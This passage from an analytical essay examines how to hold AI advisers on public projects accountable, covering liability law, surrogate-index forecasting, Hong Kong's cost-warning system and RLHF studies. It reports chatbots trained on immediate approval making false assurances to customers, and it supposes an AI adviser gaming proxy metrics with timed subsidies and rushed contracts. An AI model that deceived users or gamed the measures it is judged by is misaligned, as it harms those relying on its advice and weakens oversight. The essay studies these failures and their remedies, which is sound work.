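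By then the ministry may be too late to sue. If an AI supplier advises it in 2026 under an ordinary English contract, a claim for breach generally expires after six years, in 2032, four years before the railway opens. Signing the contract as a deed would extend this to 2038. The time limit for a negligence claim can start later, when the loss occurs or comes to light, but the claim expires at the latest 15 years after the negligent act, in 2041. The ministry would have five years from opening to establish that the forecast was careless, which is roughly how long the Clem7 lawsuits took.

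The supplier also has to be able to pay damages. RiverCity's receivers claimed A$1.68 billion from a subsidiary with net assets of A$166 million. A judgment of A$166 million would take everything such a company has, so the threat of a larger one gives it no more reason to be careful. ENR's *Arup Settles $1.7B Australia Toll Road Revenue Forecast Suit* reports that Arup's Australian business had annual revenue of about $245 million, far below the sum claimed from it.

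Contracts can remove much of the remaining liability. Arup's contract limited its liability to A$10 million and set out the terms on which others could rely on the forecast. The toll-road company had not signed that contract, and the parties were still arguing over whether the limit applied to it when the Federal Court of Australia dealt with a side issue in *Macquarie Bank Limited v Arup Pty Limited* (2016). In their standard terms, AI suppliers commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees and tell customers to check the output. The instruction to check may matter as much as the cap. In the Clem7 case, the judge noted that some investors might never have read the forecast, which raised the question of whether they could recover anything. An AI supplier could similarly argue that the ministry had relied on the official who reviewed the advice.

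European product liability law doesn't fill the gap. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI systems. But it compensates individuals for injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. Its recitals say that pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability. So neither a ministry that spent £1.3 billion on a little-used railway nor an investor in a failed toll road would have a claim under it. Britain is outside the directive, and its own product liability statute doesn't cover such losses either.

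The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims under national law, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims over bad AI advice therefore still depend mainly on ordinary contract and negligence law, which can cover purely financial loss. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. But that passenger discovered the mistake within months and could prove it with a screenshot.

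A ministry disputing advice on a railway would need far fuller records, including the answers nobody used. In the Clem7 case, the investors could base their argument on staff emails and the cautious forecast missing from the share offer. An AI system's discarded drafts could serve the same purpose if the contract requires the supplier to keep them until the time limit for claims has passed.

The ministry can deal with the risk of the supplier's insolvency by holding part of the fee in a separate account and releasing it in 2036 according to how accurate the forecast was. The incentive would be weak, because a supplier that discounts future income at 15% a year would value each pound held back at 25p in 2026. The payment should fall whether the forecast is too high or too low. A supplier worried only about lawsuits would do best to forecast too little traffic, because nobody sues when a low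 forecast stops a useful road from being built.

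## Early results as predictors of final ones: California job training and Hong Kong public works

A fee that the ministry releases only in 2036 gives an AI supplier little reason to be careful in 2026. The ministry could settle the fee much sooner if a project's first two years predicted its final result. In the earlier calculation, an auditor needed 32 completed projects, and about sixteen years, to detect an average overrun of 20%. If second-year results were as informative as final ones, the auditor would need about eight and a half years.

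A proxy is an early measurement used in place of a final outcome. Cancer researchers use tumour size as a proxy for survival. Economists have worked out how to combine several proxies into one prediction and tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Officials in Hong Kong use a simpler, related method to monitor public works.

### From 18 months of results to nine years

The method comes from *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025), which first circulated in 2016. Suppose a county wants to know how much a new training programme raises employment over nine years, but has only 18 months of results. It also has older records of people it followed for nine years. In those records, people who had a job after 18 months worked in 50% of the 36 quarters, and people who didn't worked in 20%. Having a job at 18 months therefore predicts an extra 30 percentage points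 of employment over the nine years.

The county now admits people to the new programme by lottery. After 18 months, 45% of the participants have a job, compared with 35% of those who lost the lottery. The predicted effect over nine years is 30% of that 10-point difference, or 3 percentage points.

With several early measurements, such as employment, earnings and welfare payments in each quarter, the analyst uses a regression on the older records to give each one a weight. The weighted total is a person's predicted long-run outcome, which the economists call the surrogate index. In the simplest version, the estimated effect of the programme is

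$$\hat\tau=\hat\gamma_1\Delta_1+\hat\gamma_2\Delta_2+\dots$$

where $\Delta_1$ is the programme's effect on the first early measurement and $\hat\gamma_1$ is that measurement's weight. The older records don't need to show whether anyone took part in a programme.

The lottery ensures that the two groups were alike at the start, but the method also needs two assumptions that are harder to justify. The first, surrogacy, is that the early measurements capture everything through which the programme affects the final outcome. For example, smaller school classes might raise adult earnings partly by improving social skills, which an index built from test scores would miss. The second, comparability, is that early results predict final ones in the same way for the new participants as for the people in the older records. Athey and colleagues prove that a county with only early results can't check either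 assumption from its own data.

Surrogacy can also fail even when the early measurements capture the programme's whole effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that a hidden cause may influence both the early and the late results. For example, motivated people might find jobs quickly and also keep them. If a programme then pushes less motivated people into jobs, an index based on the older records will be too high, because it will predict that these people stay as long as the motivated ones did. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to deal with such hidden causes.

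### The test on GAIN

Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN) was a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, a randomised trial gave 4,405 people access to the programme and kept 1,040 out of it. Over nine years of records, the programme raised average quarterly employment by an estimated 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-run results and tried to estimate them from the early ones. They took the weights for their index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme. They then compared the index with a naive forecast, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

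| Quarters of data used | Naive forecast (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| Actual effect over 36 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find, and the programme's effect was large at first and then faded. After six quarters, the naive forecast was nearly twice the true effect, while the index was almost exactly right. For earnings, the index predicted a gain of $239 a quarter, close to the actual gain of $249.

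With six quarters of data, the index estimated the nine-year effect with a standard error of 0.6 points, which was more precise than using the full nine years of data. The abstract puts the improvement at 35%, but the tables imply 40% or 50%, because they contain two different standard errors for the nine-year effect. The index can be more precise because much of what happens to people between the second year and the ninth has nothing to do with the programme, and the index leaves that noise out. But this precision depends on surrogacy, and the standard error doesn't account for the chance that surrogacy is false. Without that assumption, six quarters of data are compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

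Because the researchers had the long-run results, they could test both assumptions. Surrogacy failed badly with one quarter of data. Among people with the same early record, those in the programme later did 5.2 points better, which is roughly the amount by which the index was too low. With six quarters of data, this difference shrank to 0.4 points. Comparability failed even then, since Riverside residents worked about 1.1 points less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early records. This did not throw off the index, presumably because the gap was similar for participants and non-participants and so cancelled out when one group's result was subtracted from the other's. It would not have cancelled out if it had been wider for people who found work early.

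The close match at six quarters probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. By the researchers' own account, the index should reproduce the true effect exactly when it uses all 36 quarters, but their table shows 5.8 instead of 6.4. They also knew the true effect when they singled out six quarters. An official who had stopped after four quarters would have reported an effect about 25% too small.

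A more serious limitation is that nobody in Riverside could have made this forecast at the time. The other three counties ran their trials in the same years, so their nine-year results arrived no earlier than Riverside's. A real user would have had to take the weights from people who went on welfare almost a decade earlier, in a different economy and without GAIN. The test is good evidence that six quarters of work history contain most of what matters about a job programme, but weaker evidence that weights from one decade will still be right in the next.

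### Tests elsewhere

Bernard, Lee and Wang, in *Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcome data*, tried the method on nine long-running randomised trials in development economics. The index tended to be too low however they built it, though it was more precise. This fits the first few quarters of GAIN, when the early data did not yet reflect all of the programme's effects. An official who knows about the error can allow for it, but an adviser scored on the index would still have some reason to avoid programmes that work slowly.

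Companies use proxies too, because they run many experiments and can't wait years for each one. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) looked at how a company should treat each customer to raise revenue over 18 months. It reports that the index needed only one month of data to give estimates indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months, though outcomes at 18 months are much easier to predict than outcomes at nine years.

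Many companies use a cruder method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes the "autosurrogate", which is the short-run effect on some measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. The naive forecast for GAIN is an autosurrogate without the factor. To get the right answer after six quarters, forecasters would have had to know to multiply it by 0.55.

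### Hong Kong's early warnings

A ministry can't approve railways by lottery, so it can't use early results to estimate what difference an approval made, but it can still use them to predict a railway's final cost. Hong Kong's Development Bureau, which oversees the city's public works, has been doing something similar since October 2018, according to Hong Kong Polytechnic University's page *Recent Consultancy Projects*. The bureau's Project Surveillance System compares each project's spending with that of completed projects.

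The consultancy Oxford Global Projects helped to develop the AI version. The available records covered HK$450 billion of construction spending and a combined 2,700 years of project time, according to the consultancy's *AI in action* (2022). The system's main input is a project's spending each year as a percentage of its planned cost, which it compares with that of similar projects at the same point. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Britain's Association for Project Management (APM), the system divides buildings into two groups at a height of 150 metres and other works at a planned duration of six years.

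A project gets a green flag if its spending is between the 30th and 70th percentiles for its group and a red flag if it is below the 5th or above the 95th. All others are amber. Heads of department review the amber projects, and the bureau's most senior works official chairs regular meetings on the red ones. These thresholds are quite sensitive, since by construction about 10% of ordinary past projects would have been red at any given check and another 50% amber. With 200 projects under way, senior officials could expect to discuss 20 even in a year when nothing unusual had happened.

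APM describes a project with an approved estimate of HK$5.2 billion and a planned duration of three and a half years. After one year it had spent 1% of the money. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016) found in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects* that a typical three-year road project spends 17% of its final cost in the first year and a four-year one spends 9%, so about 13% would have been normal. The system raised a red flag. The project team expected to catch up later and may have been right, but the flag gave senior officials a reason to ask how.

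A second model, a neural network, forecasts the final cost from the project's progress, its planned duration and the share of the budget spent so far. For the same project it forecast HK$5.1 billion, which is 28% over the HK$4.0 billion budget APM compares it with, but slightly under the HK$5.2 billion baseline in the same article. APM doesn't explain the difference, and an official who received this warning would need to know which baseline it used.

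The bureau still presents the AI forecasts as current work. In *Measures to enhance and uplift the performance of public works projects* (Hong Kong Legislative Council, 2025), it described working with Oxford Global Projects to use AI and data from more than 800 completed projects to predict delays and overruns from the early cash flow of new ones. A bureau official told Thian, in *Hong Kong takes a platform approach to spawn innovations* (2025), that analysing payment patterns and progress can detect early signs of trouble. More than 700 officials now use the wider data platform.

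### How good are the warnings?

The published accuracy figures come from the people who built the system, and they are hard to interpret. According to APM, the AI correctly forecast red-flag overspending 69% of the time, while random flags would have been right 3% of the time. This could mean that 69% of the bad overruns got a flag, or that 69% of the flags proved right. If 30 of 1,000 projects will overrun badly and the system flags 21 of them, it has caught about 69% of the bad overruns. But if it flags 50 projects in all, 29 of the 50 it sends to senior officials for overspending are false alarms.

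The neural network's reported error of 8% is for the cost of the whole portfolio, where errors on single projects largely cancel out. In a portfolio of 25 equally large projects with independent errors, each forecast could typically be wrong by 40% while the total was wrong by only 8%. A much simpler rule might do about as well. The bureau told legislators that 510 projects with settled accounts had cost HK$173 billion in total, against approved estimates of HK$193 billion. Taking 10% off every approved estimate would have given a forecast of about HK$174 billion.

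Ian Heptinstall, commenting on APM's article, asked how the AI performed against earned value management, a standard technique that compares the work done so far with the plan and with the money spent. The two use much the same inputs. This is the right comparison, because random flags are very easy to beat. Oxford Global Projects describes the AI as matching, not beating, the best human cost estimates.

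Hong Kong's projects also provide unusually few overruns to learn from. Of 575 projects that legislators approved over ten annual sessions, only 15 needed more money. The developers put the share of overruns at 10%, apparently because they counted differently. Even at 10%, the 800 completed projects would include only about 80 overruns, spread over several types of work.

The good record mostly reflects small projects. The 510 settled projects had an average approved estimate of about HK$0.4 billion, while the 575 approved ones averaged HK$1.9 billion, so many of the largest are presumably still open. The 15 projects that went back for more money needed about HK$3.3 billion each. A system trained on the settled projects would have seen few of the cases that cost the most. (The bureau's favourable comparison with other countries comes from Flyvbjerg, a co-author of the white paper on the AI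 system. The bureau commissioned it, as it told the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2025).)

PolyU's description of a later review suggests that comparability was a problem here too. The reviewers had to account for cash-flow patterns that varied by type of project and contract, and to draw up separate curves for hospitals. Otherwise, a hospital project with normal spending for a hospital could get a red flag because it didn't match the pattern for an office block.

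If a warning leads officials to rescue a project, it looks like a false alarm afterwards, and a model retrained on that record learns to ignore a genuine warning sign. An auditor could partly test whether the warnings improve projects by comparing those just above and just below the threshold for review. Projects at the 69th and 71st percentiles hardly differ in their spending, but only those at the 71st get a review. If the reviews help, those projects should finish closer to budget. Collecting enough of them would take years, but much less time than waiting to find out whether whole railways were worth building.

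For now, a forecast like this is more useful as a second opinion than as a final judgment. Slides from the US Department of Energy (2025) describe roughly that role for machine learning. Conventional risk analysis remains the primary model, while secondary models check its ranges and predict outcomes from a project's current performance.

### When somebody is rewarded for the proxy

The surrogate index and the Hong Kong flags both rely on patterns from the past, when people mostly weren't trying to produce good values of the index. That changes once an adviser's training or a supplier's fee depends on the proxy. Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. Clicks on an informative advertisement predict sales because people who click are often interested in buying the product. A clickbait advertisement gets more clicks but no extra sales, yet it would count as a success on an index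 built on clicks.

The county's index has the same weakness. Suppose an AI adviser proposes paying employers to hire people for two quarters, timed to include the 18-month check. If this raises employment at the check by 40 points, the index predicts a long-run gain of 12 points, four times the gain from job training. But if all the jobs end with the subsidy, the real gain averages 2.2 points over the 36 quarters, less than the 3 points from job training. The adviser could propose the subsidy without intending to mislead anyone, because rewarding it for a high index during its own training favours whatever raises the index.

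Something similar could happen with railways. Suppose that 50 of 100 past railways started construction on schedule, and that 35 of these finished within budget, compared with 15 of the 50 that started late. Starting on schedule is then a good sign, probably because it usually means that the design is finished and the ground is clear. The ministry starts rewarding its AI adviser for the share of recommended projects that start on schedule. The adviser learns to recommend signing the contracts before the design is ready, which is what tie did in Edinburgh. All of the next 100 railways start on schedule. Of the 50 that would have been ready anyway, 35 still finish within budget, but only 10 of the 50 rushed ones do.

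| Out of 100 railways | Before the reward | After the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Started on schedule | 50 | 100 |
| Predicted to finish within budget | 50 | 70 |
| Actually finished within budget | 50 | 45 |

The predicted result improves by 20 railways while the real result gets worse by five, but for most of a decade the ministry would see only the first two rows.

An adviser can also score well on early results by favouring projects whose easy parts come first, without changing how anything is built. Of two rail links with the same final cost, it would recommend the one that begins on open farmland and leaves the tunnel until year six. An adviser trained on officials' ratings of its memos is judged by an even earlier proxy, because officials rate each memo before construction starts.

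Hong Kong's flags are probably harder to manipulate than a milestone, because they rely on payments that the government has to record anyway. But the project that had spent 1% of its budget could have got closer to the normal 13% by paying its contractor in advance, without any more work being done. The Development Bureau's reported savings are easier to inflate. In *LCQ21*, a written reply to a legislator in July 2025, the bureau said its cost-control office had saved HK$190 billion, or about 16% of departments' original estimates. A department that expects a 16% cut can ask for 19% more than it needs, and the office will then record a saving even though the project costs the same.

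An index can stay useful even when policies are chosen to maximise it. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, the company did better by choosing policies with the surrogate index, while policies chosen to maximise the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat what it was already doing. The index worked better because it weighted early results by their past relationship to later revenue. But the company was choosing among fairly ordinary ways of treating customers. An AI adviser that can invent new programmes has far more room to find one that the older records don't cover, such as the two-quarter subsidy.

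Using more proxies helps, as Athey and colleagues argue in the cases of clickbait and teaching to the test. Another employment check at 24 months would reveal the subsidy, unless the adviser extended it by two more quarters. Each added measurement makes the index harder to game, and eventually the easiest way to score well may be to run a good programme. Some measurements should stay out of the adviser's training so that auditors can check its advice with ones it hasn't learned to satisfy.

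Auditors can also test an index before the final outcome arrives by holding back intermediate results, as Athey and colleagues suggest. For the rail link, the ministry would use records from the first two years to predict spending and progress in year four, then compare the prediction with what happened in 2030. If the adviser had pushed the project into signing contracts too early, the contractors' claims for extra work would probably have started to arrive by then. This check would not cover the tunnel in year six, so the ministry would have to repeat it in 2032 before releasing much of the supplier's fee.

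## Chatbot advisers trained on immediate approval and on simulated outcomes

Officials can rate the memo on the rail link the afternoon they receive it, years before a system like Hong Kong's would have any spending to examine. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such ratings by training small chatbots to advise shoppers. Chatbots trained on immediate approval earned almost perfect ratings, but most of their simulated customers bought products that lacked the feature they needed. Customers did much better with chatbots trained on ratings given after the customers learned how the purchase had turned out.

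### Why approval favours optimistic advice

Someone who rates advice before its consequences arrive has to predict them, and the advice itself is often their main source of information. Suppose one memo forecasts 40,000 passengers a day for the rail link and another forecasts 25,000. An official who believes what they read will expect a better railway after reading the first memo, and will probably rate that memo higher. If the true figure is 25,000, training on such ratings pushes the system towards the wrong memo, although neither the official nor the developer wanted that. Liang and colleagues call the result positive illusion, in which the adviser invents or exaggerates good points and omits or plays down bad ones.

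Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed models that agree with a user's false belief. They used the standard mathematical description of RLHF, in which training reweights each answer by the exponential of its reward. They proved that light training makes agreement more common if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than corrections. Heavy training can make agreement more or less common, because a few answers with extreme rewards start to dominate. In their experiments, agreeing answers often had the higher average reward.

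The same algebra works for optimistic memos. Suppose every optimistic memo earns a reward $\delta$ higher than every sober one, and let $\beta$ be the strength of training. Then

$$\text{odds of optimism after training}=\text{odds before}\times e^{\beta\delta}$$

If raters prefer the optimistic memo in 60% of comparisons, $\delta$ is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. A system that starts with 30% optimistic memos then changes as follows:

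| Strength of training ($\beta$) | Optimistic memos |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

Shapira and colleagues' remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. A similar penalty for optimism would require someone to recognise an optimistic memo without knowing the outcome, which is the original problem.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

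Liang and colleagues' remedy is to change what the rater knows. They define the foresight value of an interaction as the benefit the user expects from it, given what the user believes once the conversation is over. The hindsight value is the benefit expected by a separate model of the world that hasn't seen the conversation. In simplified notation,

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)]\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s)]$$

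where $s$ is the state of the world, $U$ is the user's benefit from acting in it, $b$ is the user's belief and $P$ is the world model's. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. If the chatbot has made the customer 90% sure that a television is suitable, its foresight value is 0.8. If only a third of such televisions really are, its hindsight value is −0.33. The chatbot can raise the first number by talking, but not the second.

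In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the user makes a decision, the world model simulates what happens next, and the rater sees the result before giving feedback. The theory behind it concerns how much of the future the rater has to see. If a rater sees $N$ steps of the outcome, the estimated difference in value between two advisers is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

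where $\gamma$ is the discount factor per step, and $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible benefits in one step. This shrinks quickly for a television, but not for a railway. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, a ten-year simulation leaves out up to 68% of the largest possible difference, and a sixty-year simulation still leaves out 12%. A simulation of the rail link that stopped in 2036 would contain nearly all the costs and almost none of the benefits.

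The result also assumes that raters choose the better outcome more reliably when the difference is larger. In the first version of the study, Liang and colleagues also assumed that people accurately judge how well things have gone so far. Most importantly, the bound covers only the error from stopping early, not errors in the simulation itself. Liang and colleagues argue that although the world model may be wrong, its mistakes don't depend on what the adviser tells the user, so the adviser gains nothing by distorting the user's expectations.

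### Selling televisions

The main experiment simulated a shop. A customer who needed a particular feature chose among three products, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot had a table of the features, some marked as unspecified, but the customer could learn about them only by asking it. Liang and colleagues built similar tests for restaurants and online courses.

The advisers were two small Meta language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback, so no people took part in the training. For each task, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons, 10,000 of them for training, and wrote 1,200 further scenarios for testing. In each comparison, the simulated customer consulted the chatbots of two shops and chose the better service. It chose straight after the conversations under ordinary RLHF,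 but under what the study calls partial hindsight it first found out whether the product it had bought had the required feature.

The researchers calculated true utility from the table. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scored 0.77.

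The results below are for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the chatbot on new answers scored by a model of the customer's preferences, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it directly on stored comparisons.

| Feedback | Rating, PPO | Utility, PPO | Rating, DPO | Utility, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
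| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Full hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Training on immediate feedback raised customers' ratings but lowered their utility. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their one requirement. Training on hindsight feedback raised both ratings and utility, though ratings ended far lower than with immediate feedback, presumably because customers who know the outcome are harder to please.

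Training on simulated outcomes made the chatbots much less harmful, but still not very good. Their score of 0.18 was not far above the 0 that a chatbot would get by talking every customer out of buying. If products were equally likely to have a feature, lack it or leave it unspecified, about 70% of customers had a suitable option, and a perfect adviser would have scored about 0.7.

In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined what the trained chatbots told customers about the cheapest product. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed otherwise 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the table didn't specify whether it had the feature, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's beliefs, estimated from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, changed much less than its claims. The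 increase in percentage points was larger when the facts were missing, which is a bad sign for advice about outcomes a decade away, where facts are also missing.

### People instead of simulated customers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use the Llama-3-8B chatbots, half with each kind of training. Participants rated the service on a scale from 1 to 5, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

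| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost the same. A company that compared them on customer satisfaction would have found nothing wrong with the harmful one. Honesty also seems to have lowered the other chatbot's ratings very little.

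Liang and colleagues report a p-value of $4\times10^{-8}$ for the difference in utility, but this overstates the strength of the evidence because participants saw prepared answers from only ten shopping scenarios. Ten people reading the same answers don't provide ten independent tests of a chatbot. A simple sign test on the scenarios would have given a p-value of about 0.001 if the chatbot trained with hindsight had won all ten, and it won only most of them. The effect is still large enough to take seriously, but participants spent about five minutes on the task, had none of their own money at stake, and shopped for something that met a requirement somebody else had chosen.

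A separate check supported the use of an AI customer in training. In all ten scenarios, with 30 people each, the AI preferred the same shop as the majority. This is encouraging, though it is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75%. Most people also know something about shops, so agreement with them is more reassuring here than it would be on which of two memos about tunnelling is better.

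### Beyond the shop

The same pattern appeared with restaurants and courses, where RLHF raised immediate satisfaction and lowered utility. Liang and colleagues also gave the shop-trained Llama-3-8B standard truthfulness tests unrelated to shopping. On one set of tests for made-up information, the original model scored 0.44 on average, the RLHF version 0.43 and the hindsight version 0.50. In a test of whether answers shifted with the user's stated preferences, the rates were 68.5%, 70.0% and 66.7%, respectively. The differences are modest but mostly favour hindsight. The results show that some honesty carries over to other subjects, but none of the tests involved advice whose consequences took years to appear.

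Liang and colleagues published the study in the findings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. Nobody appears to have replicated it independently. *Machine Bullshit* has the same lead authors and used the same trained models, so it is better read as further analysis of the original experiment than as a replication. The models were small and are now old, and their training rewarded little besides customer satisfaction. Developers of current models combine many kinds of feedback, which could weaken the effect.

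### A simulated decade

Outcomes were unusually easy to simulate in the shop because whether a television has 8K resolution is settled before the customer asks, and a researcher can look it up in the table. The number of people who will take the rail link in 2036 isn't yet known. *Position* (2026), a paper that favours training AI on outcomes, points out that outcomes, unlike raters, can't be flattered, so the only remaining source of error is the difference between an outcome and its measurement. Simulated outcomes add a second source of error, the difference between the simulation and what will really happen.

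Liang and colleagues also tried a weaker simulator, using Llama-2-7B itself as the world model. With PPO, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than −0.71. This shows that a less accurate simulator can be good enough, but not that a biased one can. Suppose the rail link has an estimated cost of £1 billion, but will actually cost £1.4 billion and bring £1.3 billion of benefits. If the simulator predicts an overrun of only 10%, the rater sees a railway that cost £1.1 billion and had a net benefit of £0.2 billion. The rater therefore gives a better rating to a memo that recommended building it, and the adviser learns to recommend such railways. Liang and colleagues are right that the adviser has no reason to mislead the rater here, but the simulator's low cost estimate has already misled the rater.

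*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, a sufficiently capable system trained on its judgements will reproduce the mistakes instead of reporting the truth. A simulator that consistently underestimates costs would create such a pattern, while random errors would matter much less.

Simulators built from language models seem to lean towards optimism. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, compared simulated users with three months of records from 200 real users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The models overestimated how often people would act, for example by liking a video or buying a product, and made dissatisfied customers too polite. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found simulated group conversations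 unrealistically positive and free of conflict, and 14 of the 16 models in *OptimismBench* (2026) leaned towards good outcomes in their probability judgements. A simulator with the same bias would presumably overestimate how many passengers a train line would carry and underestimate how many people would object at the planning inquiry. The bias can be reduced. A small model built for the task in *OmniSimulator* (2026) was much less prone to it, though its developers had real users to compare it with.

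Errors can also build up over a long simulation. If a simulator inflates passenger numbers by a further 2% each year, it will have about 22% too many passengers after ten years. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) finds that simulated people change their minds more readily than real ones, and warns that simulations could drift severely if this happens repeatedly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, more complicated processes will need simulations that develop over time. In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) built one that connects people's actions to delayed consequences in a shared environment, but it covers users' work and daily life, not public investment.

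Keeping the advice out of the simulator can also leave out real effects of that advice. A cost forecast can change what a railway costs by becoming its budget, whereas describing a television to a customer doesn't change the television. The developer could give the simulator the decision and the approved budget but not the memo's arguments, so that the adviser could affect the simulated railway only in the ways it could affect a real one.

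A chatbot can also mislead raters about options they didn't choose. In one test, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended a suitable one at $950 and said it was the only match, although one at $770 was also suitable. The customer got the racks but never learned about the cheaper machine. A minister who approves the rail link is in the same position if the simulation shows a successful railway but not the bus network that would have done more for the money. The simulator therefore has to show what would have happened under each option, including building nothing.

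Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a remedy that doesn't require simulating the future. They would model what the rater believed and apply the feedback to that belief. In an early experiment, a robot hand earned approval for grasping a ball when it was only between the ball and the camera. If the developer knows that the raters believed the hand was grasping the ball, their approval still shows that they want grasping. Similarly, if an official gives a high rating to a memo that promises a £1 billion railway with 40,000 passengers, the developer could count the rating in favour of such a railway rather than the memo. The developer would still need a separate estimate of whether the rail link will turn out as promised. So far the proposal is purely theoretical.

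### Taking the outcomes from records

A developer could draw the simulated outcomes from records of completed projects instead of having a language model imagine them. This proposal is an inference from the evidence on cost overruns and simulators, and no one appears to have tested it. The adviser would write two memos about a proposed railway, and a rater would make a decision based on each. The simulator would pick a cost overrun at random from comparable railways, apply it to the cost estimate, and show the rater the result. It would do the same for passenger numbers.

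The ten invented railways used earlier to explain uplifts overran their estimated costs by an average of 41%. For a railway with an estimated cost of £1 billion and benefits of £1.3 billion, the simulator would show a profit in four cases, a loss in five and break-even in one, with an average loss of about £0.11 billion. An adviser trained on these outcomes would have less reason to recommend the railway than one trained on the imagined £0.2 billion profit.

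The closest tested support for training on simulated outcomes comes from a study of simulated users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained some assistants with a language model told to play a user, and others with a model fitted to records of real conversations. They then tested the assistants with 283 people. Assistants trained with the role-playing model beat the untrained version 51% of the time, which is no better than chance, while those trained with the fitted model beat it 58% of the time. In automated tests, using a larger simulator brought a clear improvement only when it was fitted to real conversations. There are far more records of conversations than of railways, so fitting a simulator to real records may help less for public projects.

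Using records doesn't solve the problem of fat tails if raters only choose between memos. Suppose nine railways out of ten make a profit of £100 million and the tenth loses £2 billion, so that the average railway loses £110 million. A rater who sees one outcome at a time and always prefers the memo that turned out better will still favour building in nine comparisons out of ten, and the adviser will learn to recommend building. The developer could avoid this by showing raters all ten outcomes together, or by training the adviser on the profit or loss itself.

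Random draws, like a uniform uplift, also fail to distinguish between two railways in the same class. The developer could instead use each old project's actual result, although the model may have learned in training how a well-known project turned out. The records would still contain few measured benefits and no final results for rejected schemes.

Whatever the source of the outcomes, auditors can check whether an adviser has merely learned to score well on the simulator used to train it. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse when paired with the fitted model, but the assistant trained with the fitted model also did well with role-playing models it hadn't been trained with. For the rail link, auditors could score the adviser's recommendations with a second simulator, built by another team from other countries' records. A large drop in the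 score would be a reason to distrust the adviser, and auditors could find it before the ministry approved anything. A small drop would be weaker evidence in the adviser's favor, since both simulators could be too optimistic in the same way.

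## AI forecasters scored within weeks and experts scored after 25 years

Developers now train language models on the results of public questions, such as whether a central bank has cut interest rates. New results come in every day, and training on known outcomes doesn't require a simulator. On questions that resolve within weeks or months, the best of these systems forecast about as well as the best people. Evidence about forecasts for a decade ahead is much scarcer, and the best of it comes from two small groups of people questioned in 1988 and 1997.

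### Training on questions with known answers

The training gives a model the kind of feedback that weather forecasters get. The model reads a question and news from before a certain date, reasons about it and gives a probability. A program scores the probability against the outcome, and training then makes the reasoning behind the better answers more likely. To avoid waiting for outcomes, developers usually use events that have already happened, but only after the model's original training data ended. They try to keep all later news from the model, which is hard in any back-test.

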